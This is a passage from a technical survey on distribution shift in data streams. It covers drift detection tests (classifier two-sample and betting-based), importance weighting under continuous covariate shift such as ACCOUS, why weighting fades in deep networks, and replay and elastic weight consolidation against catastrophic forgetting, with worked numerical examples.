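When Khan and Syed split image datasets into 2, 10 or 20 batches, average accuracy without the FIRE penalty fell by 36.3%, 43.7% and 52.1%. FIRE raised average accuracy by over 10% in all three cases. On Fashion-MNIST split into 20 batches, it raised one batch's accuracy from 70.6% to 81.9%. On tabular data split into folds, the gain was up to 28.3%.

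The table compares FIRE with the best competing method in some of their other experiments.

| Data | Best competing method | FIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, mildest rotation shift | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium rotation shift | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| Heart-disease records | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| Breast-cancer records | 79.9% | 73.6% |
| FEMNIST (handwriting), federated | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, federated | 50.6% | 52.1% |
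| CIFAR-100, federated | 28.8% | 29.6% |

The abstract's gains of 5.1% over importance weighting and 5.3% over federated methods are relative. In absolute terms, they are 3.8 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 3.5 on FEMNIST.

Shift probably doesn't explain the whole loss from splitting. If the splits were random, two halves of a 60,000-image dataset would typically differ in the mean of any feature by less than 0.01 standard deviations, which is far too little to reduce a model's accuracy by a third. Each model also had less data to learn from. FIRE uses the validation set during training, so accuracy on that set is no longer an independent test.

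*PICSC*, a related 2026 method by Khan, Mirza and Syed, corrects a federated client only when a measure of shift exceeds a threshold. All of these methods still require knowing the target in advance, so they don't predict the learner's performance on an unknown next batch.

### Tests that respect the order of the data

The most direct way to test a model on the next batch is to have it predict the labels before training on them. Each label is then used first for testing and afterwards for training. If labels arrive late, the model must be scored on the predictions it made when the inputs arrived, because it may have trained on later batches since then.

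To measure forgetting, the learner can hold out a sample of every batch and test the current model on all the held-out samples. If the target distribution is fixed, the learner can test on one set that represents it.

These tests can disagree about which model is better. Suppose model A trains only on the newest batch, and model B also trains on stored examples from earlier batches. The accuracies below are invented.

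| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 2, before training on it | 70% | 70% |
| Batch 3, before training on it | 84% | 76% |
| Batch 1, after all training | 55% | 86% |
| Batch 2, after all training | 77% | 87% |
| Batch 3, after all training | 93% | 88% |
| **Average when predicting before training** | **77%** | **73%** |
| **Average over all past batches** | **75%** | **87%** |
| **Fixed test set that resembles batch 3** | **93%** | **88%** |

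Model A is more accurate on the next batch and the fixed test set, but model B is much more accurate over all past batches. If the fixed test set resembled batch 1 instead, model B would be more accurate there too, at 86% compared with 55%. With 500 held-out examples per batch, the standard error of an 87% accuracy is about 1.5 points, small enough to detect most of these differences.

The predict-first average combines the scores of several successive models, so it isn't an estimate of the final model's accuracy and can miss forgetting.

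Choosing settings such as the learning rate by their accuracy over the whole stream gives the early models information that was not available when they made their predictions.

### Training a classifier to detect drift

Labels may take months to arrive, but the learner can check the inputs immediately. A common method is to train a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell old inputs from new ones. If both come from the same distribution, the discriminator's expected accuracy is 50%, however good it is.

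Jang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, adapted this idea to streams. Their detector repeats five steps:

1. Take one new input from the stream and draw one old input at random from the training set.
2. Let the discriminator classify each of them as old or new.
3. Count its correct answers over the last w pairs, and compute an exact confidence interval for its accuracy.
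4. Report a shift if the interval excludes 50%.
5. Train the discriminator on the two inputs.

Since the discriminator classifies each input before training on it, its accuracy is a fair estimate without a separate held-out set. With w = 100 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector reports a shift if at least 119 of the 200 answers are correct. (It also does so if at most 81 are correct, because the interval is two-sided.)

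Detecting drift takes far more inputs when the distributions are similar. If the discriminator is right 70% of the time, about 80 inputs give an 80% chance of detection at the 1% significance level. If it is right 52% of the time, the same chance requires about 7,300. In the earlier Gaussian stream, 52% is the best possible accuracy for neighbouring batches, so slow drift is much easier to detect by comparing new inputs with a fixed early batch.

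Jang and colleagues tested the method on pictures of dogs, with 60 breeds as the old inputs and 60 others as the new ones. The new breeds were also new classes, but the detector used only the images. After a sudden switch, the method needed 190 samples to reach a detection rate of 80%, while a version that held out every second example for testing needed 720. One competitor, based on a learned kernel, needed 180, but its false-alarm rate was 1.7–2.5%, above the 1% limit. When the share of new breeds rose in steps, the method needed 620 samples and the kernel test 790, while the other five methods never reached 80%.

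### Why repeated tests give false alarms

The 1% limit applies to each check separately. Over 100 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Overlapping windows slow this increase but don't stop it. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that a test designed for a fixed sample will eventually give a false alarm when repeated on an endless stream, even if the model remains stable.

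*Who Drifted* (2026) compares tests for drift in the scores of a language model that grades other models' answers. A rolling z-test, which the paper describes as the industry default, gave false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift from one dataset and 67% of those from another. A test designed for continuous monitoring had a false alarm rate of 3%, and it detected 97% of each of the three kinds of drift on the first dataset.

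A simple remedy is to make each check stricter than the last, so that the false-alarm probabilities add up to a fixed total. For a total of 1%, the false-alarm probability at check t could be 0.01 × 6/(π²t²). By the hundredth check, this is about six in ten million, so detecting a late shift requires very strong evidence. For this reason, Jang and colleagues limited the false-alarm probability of each check rather than the total, and accepted occasional false alarms.

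### Betting that the data are not i.i.d.

An anytime-valid test limits the probability of ever giving a false alarm, however often someone checks it. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews such tests for data streams. They work like a series of fair bets against the i.i.d. assumption.

After each example, the test gives every example so far a score for how strange it looks among the others. The p-value of the newest example is

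p_n = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) / n

where the equal scores include its own, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If the data are i.i.d., the newest example is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. After a shift, new examples tend to look strange and their p-values are low.

Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each example, where p is the example's p-value. The gambler gains money whenever p is below 0.5. Under i.i.d. data, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of ever reaching c units is at most 1/c. If the alarm sounds at 100 units, the probability of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 1%.

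If a shift makes every p-value 0.05, the gambler's money grows by a factor of 1.45 with each example and passes 100 after 13 examples. But if 1,000 examples without a shift come first, the gambler typically loses almost everything before the shift, and the alarm comes about 135 examples after it.

Better betting strategies lose less by spreading the money over several options, one of which is not to bet. Vovk also describes versions that limit only how often false alarms occur, so they can react faster to late shifts.

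Vovk applied a test of this kind to a collection of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. The money grew enormously, which is strong evidence that the sequence of digits is not i.i.d. Vovk suggests retraining a model when new data stop being i.i.d.

The test also adds new examples to the pool it compares later ones with. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how this weakens the evidence. If 1,000 old examples are followed by 1,000 new ones that all look equally strange, half the pool is new by the end, and the average p-value has risen from almost 0 to 0.25.

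One way to avoid this is to compare new data with a fixed calibration set. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) found that as few as 30 calibration examples were enough to effectively control the average time to a false alarm. At the same false-alarm level, monitors that learned what kind of change to look for also detected shifts faster than monitors that used a fixed measure.

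### Ignoring harmless shifts

A test of the i.i.d. assumption raises an alarm for any shift it can detect, even one that makes the model's task easier. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give the example of a model that predicts sepsis. If more patients are young adults, who are well represented in the training data and easier to predict, no alarm is needed. A much older population or a new microbe that is especially severe in children could be a problem.

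Their method runs two betting tests, one on the inputs alone and one on the model's errors on labelled examples. Once the first test detects a shift, the second weights the old errors by an estimated density ratio and raises an alarm if the errors on new data don't match the weighted old ones.

| Inputs-only test | Weighted error test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Covariate shift that weighting can handle |
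| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for weighting |
| No alarm | Alarm | Change in P(y\|x) |

On medical-expenditure data, Prinster and colleagues created a shift that made the model's prediction intervals more reliable. The unweighted error test still raised an alarm, but the weighted one didn't. When they changed the labelling rule on three datasets, the weighted test detected the change after 116–190 examples on average, compared with 537–803 for an earlier anytime-valid method that tracks how often the intervals miss the true value.

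The diagnoses are less certain than the table suggests. If both tests sound an alarm, P(y|x) may have changed along with the inputs. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the estimated weights are exactly right and that the inputs change once, to a new fixed distribution. On a stream that keeps drifting, an alarm may mean only that the weights are out of date. (Versions of the paper before the fifth also left out an assumption that the main theorem needs. Prinster and colleagues state that the correction doesn't affect their experiments.)

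### What detection cannot show

A large change in the inputs can be harmless. In the y = x² example, a discriminator can separate the two input ranges almost perfectly, but the quadratic model is correct on both.

A small change can also do damage. If 2% of new inputs are of a type that never appeared before, and the model gets them all wrong, its error rises by about two percentage points. The best possible discriminator then tells old inputs from new ones correctly only 51% of the time, and it would need about 29,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 1% significance level.

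Some tests therefore take the model into account. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains additional classifiers to match the model on its training data but disagree with it as often as possible on the new inputs. If they disagree unusually often, the training data don't determine the right predictions for those inputs. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compares how much each feature contributes to the predictions on old and new data. Both approaches are more relevant to the model than comparing inputs alone, but neither measures its accuracy.

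Unlabelled inputs also cannot show whether P(y|x) has changed, as the first section explained, but a change in the inputs may still be a useful warning. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) suggests predicting the size of the shift in P(y|x) from the size of the input shift. This relies on a past correlation between the two shifts, which may not continue.

A few labels help a great deal. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small labelled sample with many unlabelled inputs. In its simplest form, the estimate of the current loss is

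average predicted loss on the unlabelled inputs + average of (true loss − predicted loss) on the labelled ones

The second average corrects the bias in the predicted losses, provided the labelled examples are a random sample of the current data. If the predictions are good, the corrections vary little and a small sample is enough.

Even with labels, a test can refute the assumption of covariate shift but not confirm it. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares the errors on a labelled target sample with the weighted errors on old data. A mismatch means that P(y|x) has changed or the weights are wrong, but a match doesn't prove that P(y|x) is unchanged or that the weights are right. For example, if every old label was 1 above the prediction and every new label is 1 below it, the absolute errors are identical even though the labelling rule has changed.

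Comparing labels would reveal this change, but only where old and new inputs overlap. If the old pictures all show deer in green undergrowth and the new ones all show deer in snow, there are no similar pictures to compare, and we have to use knowledge about deer to justify the claim that the labelling rule stayed the same.

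## Can importance weighting be carried over to a stream?

Importance weighting lets labelled data from one distribution stand in for data from another. To compute the weights, the learner has to know the target distribution. If the target is the next batch, its inputs haven't arrived yet, so the learner can only assume they will resemble recent ones.

The learner also needs enough target inputs to estimate the density ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* guarantees good estimates only if the number of unlabelled inputs grows as a power of the number of labelled examples. A stream may supply only one input before the distribution shifts again.

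Finally, the labelled data must overlap with the target, and steady drift reduces that overlap. Suppose 10,000 labelled inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the mean of the stream rises by 0.1 per batch, as in the earlier Gaussian example. After the mean moves by m, the effective sample size is 10,000 × e^(−m²), even if the learner knows the density ratio exactly, which is about 3,700 after 10 batches, 183 after 20 and 1.2 after 30.

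Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces their variance. But as Zhang and colleagues note in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, the best power depends on the severity of the shift, the noise and how badly the model is misspecified. On a stream, the severity keeps changing, so a power that suits one batch may not suit the next.

### Recent inputs or all inputs?

Suppose the labelled data are 90% type A and 10% type B. An unlabelled stream of one input per round starts with the same mix, and the share of type B rises steadily to 90% over 10,000 rounds. The correct weight for type B is its current share divided by 0.1. Halfway through, the share is 50%, so the correct weight is 5. The table shows how well the learner can estimate this weight from different amounts of history.

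| Inputs used | Error in the share from old data | Error in the share from noise | Typical error in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 | 0.02 points | 22 points | 2.2 |
| Last 430 | 1.7 points | 2.4 points | 0.3 |
| All 5,000 | 20 points | 0.6 points | 2.0 |

A window of about 430 inputs is best at this speed of drift. If the share rose 100 times faster, the best window would be about 20 inputs, and the typical error in the weight would be about 1.4. The smallest achievable error therefore grows roughly as the cube root of the speed of drift. A learner that doesn't know the speed can't work out the best window in advance.

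### How ACCOUS chooses the amount of history

The 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues on continuous covariate shift proposes an algorithm called ACCOUS, which tries many windows at once. It starts with N_0 labelled examples from an initial distribution and then receives only unlabelled inputs. In each round, it does the following:

1. **Compare old and new inputs.** A logistic regression learns to tell the initial inputs from the current ones. As in the offline recipe, its odds that an input is current serve as the weight, so an 80% chance gives a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.
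2. **Update several base learners.** Each base learner fits its own version of this regression, starting afresh at the beginning of a fixed interval. The intervals have lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At round 10,000, 14 base learners are active. The one with intervals of 512 rounds has been learning since round 9,728, and the oldest since round 8,192.
3. **Combine them.** A meta-learner averages the base learners' parameters, giving more weight to those that have had lower losses.
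4. **Retrain the predictor.** The combined regression gives a weight to each of the N_0 labelled examples, and the predictor minimises the weighted loss on them.

The number of active base learners grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so trying many windows is cheap.

### How large is the remaining error?

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the predictor's average excess risk, measured against the best model for each round, is at most

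N_0^(−1/2) + max(T^(−1/3) V_T^(1/3), T^(−1/2))

where T is the number of rounds and V_T is the total drift. To compute V_T, we add up the absolute differences between the input densities of neighbouring rounds. One jump between two distributions that don't overlap adds 2.

The first term is the error from having only N_0 labelled examples, and the second is the error from estimating the ratio. The proof bounds the dynamic regret of the ratio estimates by about T^(1/3) V_T^(2/3). The average error in the ratio is at most of the order of the square root of the average regret per round, which gives T^(−1/3) V_T^(1/3). This is the cube root of the average drift per round, as in the window example.

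The table applies the formula to the stream of types A and B, with N_0 = T = 10,000 and constants ignored.

| Share of type B | V_T | Second term | Whole bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Rises once from 10% to 90% | 1.6 | 0.054 | 0.064 |
| Switches between 10% and 90% every 100 rounds | 158 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Switches every round | 16,000 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

More labelled data would hardly help on the drifting streams, because the first term is only 0.01. For the slow rise, the second term would fall to 0.01 if the same change took 1.6 million rounds. If the loss can't exceed 1, the bound for the fastest stream is useless.

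These numbers show how the bound scales but don't predict actual errors, because the constants can be very large. Besides the upper limit on the density ratio, the proof assumes that the ratio's logarithm is exactly a weighted sum of the chosen features in every round. This assumption is easy to satisfy with two types of input, but mixtures of more complicated distributions generally violate it.

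Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama (2025), in *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses*, later improved a general bound on dynamic regret for losses such as the logistic loss. Their bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters d, whereas an earlier result by other researchers grew as d^(10/3). For ten parameters, this factor falls from about 2,150 to 10. The dependence on time T and drift is still T^(1/3) times the two-thirds power of the drift.

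### Experiments with ACCOUS

Zhang and colleagues tested ACCOUS over 10,000 rounds and averaged the results of five runs. They mixed two fixed distributions in proportions that changed linearly, as a square wave, as a sine wave or by random switches. The table gives the classification error on synthetic data with one new input per round. The third column shows the error of the best of four methods that estimate the ratio from the current round alone.

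| Drift | No adaptation | Current round only | All history | ACCOUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 32.85% | 36.26% | 27.13% | 27.69% |
| Square wave | 33.19% | 35.13% | 34.82% | 29.30% |
| Sine wave | 32.80% | 35.83% | 33.15% | 31.08% |
| Random switches | 34.11% | 36.28% | 34.91% | 29.55% |

Weights from a single input performed worse than no weights. Using all history helped under linear drift but slightly hurt under the other three patterns. ACCOUS helped under all four. On the square wave, its meta-learner gave the most weight to the base learner whose interval matched the time between switches.

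On four real datasets with artificial drift and five inputs per round, ACCOUS had the lowest average error in almost every case. The clearest exception was the Breast dataset under linear drift, where the simpler estimator that uses all history had an error of 3.59%, compared with 4.60% for ACCOUS and 10.25% without adaptation. Under the other three drift patterns on that dataset, ACCOUS was better by about one percentage point. ACCOUS may have done worse under linear drift because it keeps restarting its base learners, so none uses the whole stream, which discards useful data when drift is slow.

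Some of the other gains are uncertain. On the Diabetes dataset, ACCOUS reduced the error under linear drift from 39.55% to 35.92%, but the standard deviation across runs was over 6 points.

They also used a stream with natural drift, made of American high-school yearbook photographs in chronological order. The classifier, trained on photographs from before 1945, had to predict each student's gender. The estimator that uses all history did well at first but made large errors after about 400 rounds of ten photographs. ACCOUS had the lowest error of the methods tested.

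### What if the stream has labels?

ACCOUS addresses a harder problem than sequential training with labels, because it has no labelled examples to weight if the stream moves to inputs missing from the initial dataset.

Labels can improve on Zhang and colleagues' rate in a well-specified stream with pure covariate shift, where the best model stays fixed. The smooth-data result by Block and colleagues then gives an average error of order T^(−1/2) for a learner that keeps all its labelled data. At 10,000 rounds this is 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the fast-switching stream above, again ignoring constants. Zhang and colleagues argue that labels would hardly improve their rate, citing a lower bound with the same dependence on T for learners that receive labels, but that bound covers general convex losses, for which the best model can move.

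If the model is misspecified, weighting can still help a learner that receives labels, by reweighting its stored batches to match the current target distribution. The overlap problem is then much smaller, because the stored data includes recent examples. But weighting alone doesn't prevent forgetting, because a learner can't reweight batches it has deleted.

### Does weighting affect deep networks?

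Even correct weights may have little effect on a network that can fit all its training data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, with class weights of up to 256 to 1 in either direction. Early in training, the network predicted the heavily weighted class more often, but after enough passes through the data, this effect disappeared for most of the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values.

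The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, this took over 100 passes through the training data, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

A small example shows why. Suppose a classifier has the score ax + b and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. It has one negative example at x = −1 with weight 1, and one positive example at x = 1 with weight 9. For correctly classified examples, the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−z), where z is the score in favour of the right class. The total loss is therefore about

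9e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−(a − b))

For a given slope a, the best b is half the logarithm of 9, or about 1.1, which puts the boundary between the classes at x = −1.1/a. Training can always reduce the loss by raising a, so the boundary drifts back towards 0, where it would be without weights.

| Slope a | Boundary with the exponential loss | Boundary with a loss of 1/z |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.55 | −0.5 |
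| 5 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 10 | −0.11 | −0.5 |
| 20 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

The slope grows only with the logarithm of training time. With a step size of 0.1, it reaches 5 after about 250 steps and 10 after about 37,000, so the weights lose their influence slowly.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the fading effect mathematically. For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent approaches the same boundary whatever the weights: the one with the largest margin, or distance to the nearest examples. The weights don't change this boundary because an integer weight is equivalent to repeating an example, and copies of a point don't change the distance to it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the result to weights that change during training but eventually settle.

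Regression has the same problem. If a linear model can fit every label exactly, gradient descent on the squared error converges to the perfect fit nearest to its starting point, with or without importance weights.

Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by class, so their experiments concern label shift. The theory for separable data covers any positive weights, including density ratios for inputs, but direct tests under covariate shift are scarce. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, trained models to distinguish animals from vehicles and shifted the ratios of cats to dogs and cars to trucks. Weighting didn't help, but all the models, including one trained without any shift, had an accuracy of about 50%. None had learned the task, so the result doesn't show whether weighting works.

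### Making the weights count

One response is to stop training early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network began to distinguish the two rare classes from each other at step 183, whereas with weights it had learned all the classes at similar rates by step 70. Their simplified model reaches the same solution with or without weights, so weighting changes only how quickly it learns each distinction. A learner that makes just a few passes over each batch of a stream may therefore benefit from weighting, although they didn't test drifting data.

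Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) also preserves some of the effect, because it stops the slope from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found this in their networks, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not preserve the effect. They object that with L2 regularisation, the strength of the correction depends on the penalty, which is unrelated to the shift.

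Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the exponential loss instead of the size of the network. They replace it with a loss that falls more slowly for correctly classified examples, such as 1/z. In the table above, this keeps the best boundary at −0.5 for every slope. (Gradient descent on a and b together ends near −0.35, which still depends on the weights.)

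In their experiments, the new loss improved accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. They tested it on imbalanced classes and on photographs of faces whose subgroup proportions changed, which is closer to covariate shift. However, their guarantee for imbalanced classes uses weights near the cube of the imbalance. If one class has ten times as many examples as the other, the rare class gets a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. Even exact density ratios are therefore not always the best weights for such a loss.

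Another option is to train only the last layer on fixed features. If there are more examples than parameters and the classes overlap, the layer can't fit every label, so the importance weights still affect which examples it fits better. *Thumb on the Scale (2025)* studies the best weights for this case. ACCOUS also updated only the last layer in its image experiments, so we can't tell from its results whether weighting would work when a whole network trains on the stream.

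There is evidence that weights can matter in large networks. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, update the weights in every mini-batch by comparing the network's losses or internal features on training data with those on a small labelled sample from the target. They trained an 18-layer network on ImageNet, a large image collection, after randomly changing 40% of the labels. Weighting raised accuracy from 57.7% to up to 65.9%. But the method needed 20,000 correctly labelled images, and the weights corrected for wrong labels, not a change in the inputs. Their experiments on smaller datasets used wrong labels or imbalanced classes.

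### Weighting only what matters

Other recent work avoids the density ratio or tries to make it easier to estimate. *TILT (2026)* corrects for covariate shift without computing the ratio. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator (2025)* takes ratios from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and lets the user define the target with a written prompt. Such prompts could help if we can describe the next batch before it arrives, but the experiments used a fixed target.

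Weighting by every feature can also add variance without correcting anything. This happens with camera-trap pictures if their brightness changes but doesn't affect which animal they show. In the first section's example, a second shifted feature reduced the effective sample size from 123 to 15. If that feature is irrelevant to the labels, leaving it out of the weights restores the effective sample size to 123.

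In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore train a network to compress the inputs into a few features that predict the label, and estimate the ratio from those features alone. Under their assumptions, the bound on excess risk falls with the sample size n as n^(−β/(2β + d)) instead of n^(−β/(2β + p)), where p is the number of original features, d is the number of learned ones, and β measures how smooth the functions are. With β = 2, p = 100 and d = 5, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data using the learned features, compared with about 4.5 million billion times as much using the original ones.

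Their method had the highest average accuracy of four variants on six datasets, all with a fixed target. The improved rate requires the learned features to keep everything that matters for the label. Since the network learns them from the old labelled data, it may discard a feature that becomes important only after the inputs drift. For example, a network trained on pictures without deer may discard information about antlers. Two pictures with the same learned features could then need different labels, and P(y | features) would change even though P(y | x) had not.

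## Do replay and penalties on parameter change repair the damage?

A learner can't reweight old batches it has deleted, so it has to keep something in their place. Replay keeps some old examples and mixes them into later training. A penalty on parameter change needs only the old parameter values and, in some versions, an estimate of how much each one mattered.

### Replay as partial pooling

Suppose a share ρ of each mini-batch comes from a buffer of old examples, and the rest comes from the current batch t. If the buffer represents the old data well, the expected gradient is

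(1 − ρ)∇L_t + ρ∇L_old

Pooled training would use π_t∇L_t + (1 − π_t)∇L_old, where π_t is the current batch's share of all the data so far. The difference is the remaining bias:

(1 − ρ − π_t)(∇L_t − ∇L_old)

The bias disappears when ρ = 1 − π_t, which means 50% replay for the second of two equal batches and 80% for the fifth of five. The table shows the effect on the straight line fitted to y = x² when the old range is [0, 1] and the new range is [1, 2].

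| Share of replay | Error on [0, 1] | Error on [1, 2] | Error over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | 0.006 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 1.05 | 0.007 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A little replay goes a long way here: 10% removes almost four fifths of the error on the old range.

If one model fits every label, the share of replayed examples affects only how fast the model learns. In the snow-and-antlers example, any positive share leads to the true weights (0, 1). In the example with slowly turning inputs, where the squared error on the first input rose to 0.97, storing one copy of that input is enough to recover the true weights, because that input and any later one together determine both weights. But after a turn of 1°, the second feature is still nearly zero in the new input, so gradient descent would need thousands of steps, and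 noisy labels would make the estimate poor.

### What the buffer holds

The formula assumes a representative buffer. In the five-batch example, the share of type B rises from 10% to 90%, and the one-number model is training on the fifth batch. A large buffer drawn evenly from the first four batches has 40% type B, so 80% replay gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, which is the pooled fit. If the buffer holds only the most recent old batch, 80% replay gives 0.74.

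Reservoir sampling keeps a buffer representative of the stream so far, even when the stream's final length is unknown. Once a buffer of m places is full, the n-th example enters it with probability m/n and replaces a random stored example. Every example so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer.

A small replay buffer adds random error that depends on which old examples it holds. The expected squared error from this choice is about 0.008 with 20 random examples and about 0.0008 with 200. Longer training doesn't reduce it, because the learner keeps seeing the same examples. A deep network can also memorise a small buffer, after which the stored examples produce almost no gradient and so hardly correct the model.

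The earlier experiments on rotated digits and web text are consistent with this. When the digit networks had all their old data, their performance dropped but then recovered. With all their old data, the web models did almost as well on old text as with pooled training, but did worse on current text. Only the digit experiment isolates a change in inputs.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which holds each parameter near its old value with a strength that depends on its importance. They derived it from Bayes' rule. For an old batch A and a new batch B,

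log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − constant

The first term on the right is minus the loss on B. All the information about A is in p(θ | A), which is far too complicated to store for a neural network. EWC approximates it with a normal distribution centred on the old parameters θ_A, which leads to the loss

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ_A,i)²

F_i is the Fisher information for parameter i, the average squared derivative of the log predicted probability. Near a minimum it matches the curvature of the loss, but it needs only first derivatives, so calculating it takes little compute. λ sets how much the old batch counts.

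In linear regression with unit label noise, the full Fisher matrix equals H_A in Störk's formula for the rise in the old loss. A penalty that uses the full matrix with λ = 1 therefore gives the same result as training on A and B together. EWC keeps only the diagonal, so it ignores how changes in one parameter can compensate for changes in another.

The table shows both penalties on the snow-and-antlers example, along with a plain ℓ2 penalty, which weights all parameters equally. All runs use λ = 1 and continue to convergence. In the lower half, the picture with snow, antlers and a deer comes first.

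| Order | Penalty | Final weights | Squared error, old picture | Squared error, new picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow alone first | None | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| | Plain ℓ2 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| | Diagonal Fisher | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| | Full Fisher | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Snow and antlers first | None | (0, 0.5) | 0.13 | 0 |
| | Plain ℓ2 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| | Diagonal Fisher | (0.17, 0.5) | 0.06 | 0.03 |
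| | Full Fisher | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal penalty works perfectly when the old picture involves only one of the two features. When it involves both, the old prediction depends only on the sum of the weights, so the learner could lower one weight and raise the other by the same amount without changing that prediction, but the penalty resists this.

The diagonal penalty can still help when no model fits all the data. For the two ranges of y = x², the average error is 0.17 with the penalty, 0.67 without a penalty, and 0.09 with pooled training.

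Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits with permuted pixels. Plain SGD forgot the earlier permutations. A uniform ℓ2 penalty reduced the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the second permutation properly. EWC learned a long sequence of permutations with only a modest rise in error, whereas earlier methods had managed at most two.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" also measured how much the parameters important for one pixel permutation overlapped with those important for another. When the permutations shuffled only a small square in the middle of the image, the overlap was large in every layer. When they shuffled almost the whole image, the network used largely separate parameters in its early layers but still shared the later ones, which is consistent with a shift that changes the inputs but not the classes.

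Choosing λ is difficult in practice because the same λ gives a much weaker penalty once the network has become confident. In a binary classifier, each example's contribution to the Fisher information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0099 when p = 0.99.

### Plain penalties and limited training

The plain ℓ2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖w − w_(t−1)‖² to the loss, so the learner needs only its previous weights to compute it. It does better in later work than in the 2016 experiment. Levinstein and colleagues cite studies in which it often matched Fisher-based penalties.

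Stopping early has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. In linear regression, along a direction where the loss has curvature h, the ℓ2 penalty leaves a fraction λ/(h + λ) of the distance to the new best fit. N gradient steps of size γ leave (1 − γh)^N. With λ = 1, the penalty leaves 50% of the distance if h is 1 and 91% if h is 0.1. Seven steps of size 0.1 leave 48% and 93%, respectively.

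Levinstein and colleagues used this similarity to analyse both methods together. They assumed that one set of weights fits every batch and that batches come in random order with repetition. With a fixed penalty that depends on the planned number of batches k, the expected loss falls as (log k)/k. To reach the optimal 1/k, they increased the penalty over time:

λ_t = (13R²/3)(k + 1)/(k − t + 2)

R is the largest factor by which any batch's data matrix stretches a vector. With R = 1 and k = 100, λ rises from 4.3 on the first batch to 219 on the last. In the direction with the largest possible curvature, the first batch corrects 19% of the error and the last corrects less than 0.5%. The equivalent schedule for limited training reduces the number of steps in the same proportion. Both schedules require knowing k in advance, which is a problem when the stream has no planned end.

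### Is the penalty still needed for the optimal rate?

Levinstein and colleagues left open whether regularisation was essential for the 1/k rate or just convenient for the proof. The 2026 results on unregularised training show that it isn't essential. Levinstein and colleagues bounded the expected loss by 20R²/(k + 1) times the initial squared distance from the true weights. In the same setting, the theorem of Dereziński and Dong reduces that factor to 1.5R²/(k + 1) without any penalty, though a smaller bound doesn't prove that the error itself is smaller.

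Penalties remain useful when the labels are noisy. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the average squared distance from the true weights as the number of weights and the number of examples per batch grow together. Without a penalty, the learner fits the noise in each new batch, and the resulting error persists however many batches arrive.

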